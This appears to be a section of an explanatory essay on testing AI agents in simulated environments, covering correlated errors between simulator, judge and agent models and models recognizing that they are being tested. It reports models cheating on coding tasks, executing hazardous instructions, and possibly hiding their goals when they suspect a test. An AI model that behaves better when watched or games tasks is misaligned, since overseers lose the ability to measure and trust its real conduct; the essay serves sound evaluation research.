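Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

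| Set of answers | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models should choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. But pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, as did pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

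Suppose, as an invented example, that the simulator is wrong about 30% of the commands that the agent misunderstands. If the two make the same error in 60% of those cases, the simulation hides 18% of the agent's mistakes. If they do so in only a third, it hides 10%. The real figures could be quite different, because Kim and colleagues studied exam questions, not simulated tools.

They also had some of the models judge the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer. Anthropic saw a hint of this in Petri, where GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did.

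The choice of simulator also affects whether a quirk shows up. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same scenarios with different simulators, GPT-5 barely brought out the growing excitability. With GPT-5, the altered and unaltered models scored about one point apart on a ten-point scale, compared with about six points with the other simulators. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model didn't have the quirk.

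Researchers still often give several roles to one model. In the OpenAI coding study, GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 tried to spot the simulations. The judge may have overlooked flaws that another company's model would notice. Petri's first audit reduced this risk by averaging over all 25 combinations of auditor and judge. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The handover makes the tool more independent but doesn't make the models' errors less similar.

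Comparing the simulation with a real environment is a stronger check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) scores simulated responses against what real environments returned, in 2,170 cases across seven domains. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses two text games and has an agent attempt each task once in the real game and once in the simulation. A tester could use the same design to measure blind spots shared by the agent and the simulator, by checking whether the simulation is less accurate on tasks the agent fails in the real environment.

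### Agents that recognize a test

The CoinRun agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may work out that a scene is a test and behave better than it would in real use. The imagined rollout is then misleading even if the simulator gets every file and email right.

Models can often tell tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked, labelled nearly all traditional evaluations as tests, but only about one in twenty real conversations and about the same share of simulations built from real conversations.

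A model that can recognize a test when asked may not act on that recognition. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots in a conventional simulator, found that three models behaved unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning mentioned a possible test. Suspecting a test may not have caused the safer behavior, since an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test where refusing might be correct, but it still carried out the hazardous instruction.

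Agents that recognize a simulation can also cause false alarms. If they expose a harmless company because they think they are in a story, the audit overstates how likely they would be to do so at a real company.

More realistic simulations help somewhat. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote scenarios and added a filter for implausible events, which cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by nearly half. Models can suspect a test without mentioning it, so Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger's *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026) showed a judge an audit and a real session side by side and asked which was real. Giving the auditor real code and tool descriptions raised the share of audits that fooled the judge from about 5% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks at about the same rate with or without these resources. The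 measure is rough, since Menon found that a judge's verdict can depend on which transcript it reads first.

The scenes a tester most needs are the hardest to make realistic, because a scene that separates the intended goal from a proxy is often unusual, and an unusual scene looks like a test. When Kissane and colleagues simulated an agent learning that it was about to be shut down, real code and tools barely helped, because the agent could tell from the situation itself that it was being tested. Making the temptation less obvious creates another problem, which is that the agent may not notice it. In Petri 2.0, some agents missed the subtler opportunities to misbehave, so those runs didn't show what they would have done if they had noticed.

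An agent that hides its goal whenever it recognizes a test increases the number of rollouts a search needs, just as a world model that renders distinguishing scenes badly did in the earlier calculation. If the agent recognizes every distinguishing scene as a test, no number of rollouts is enough, even in a perfect simulator. Repeating the test with real tools might not help, because the agent could recognize that test too.
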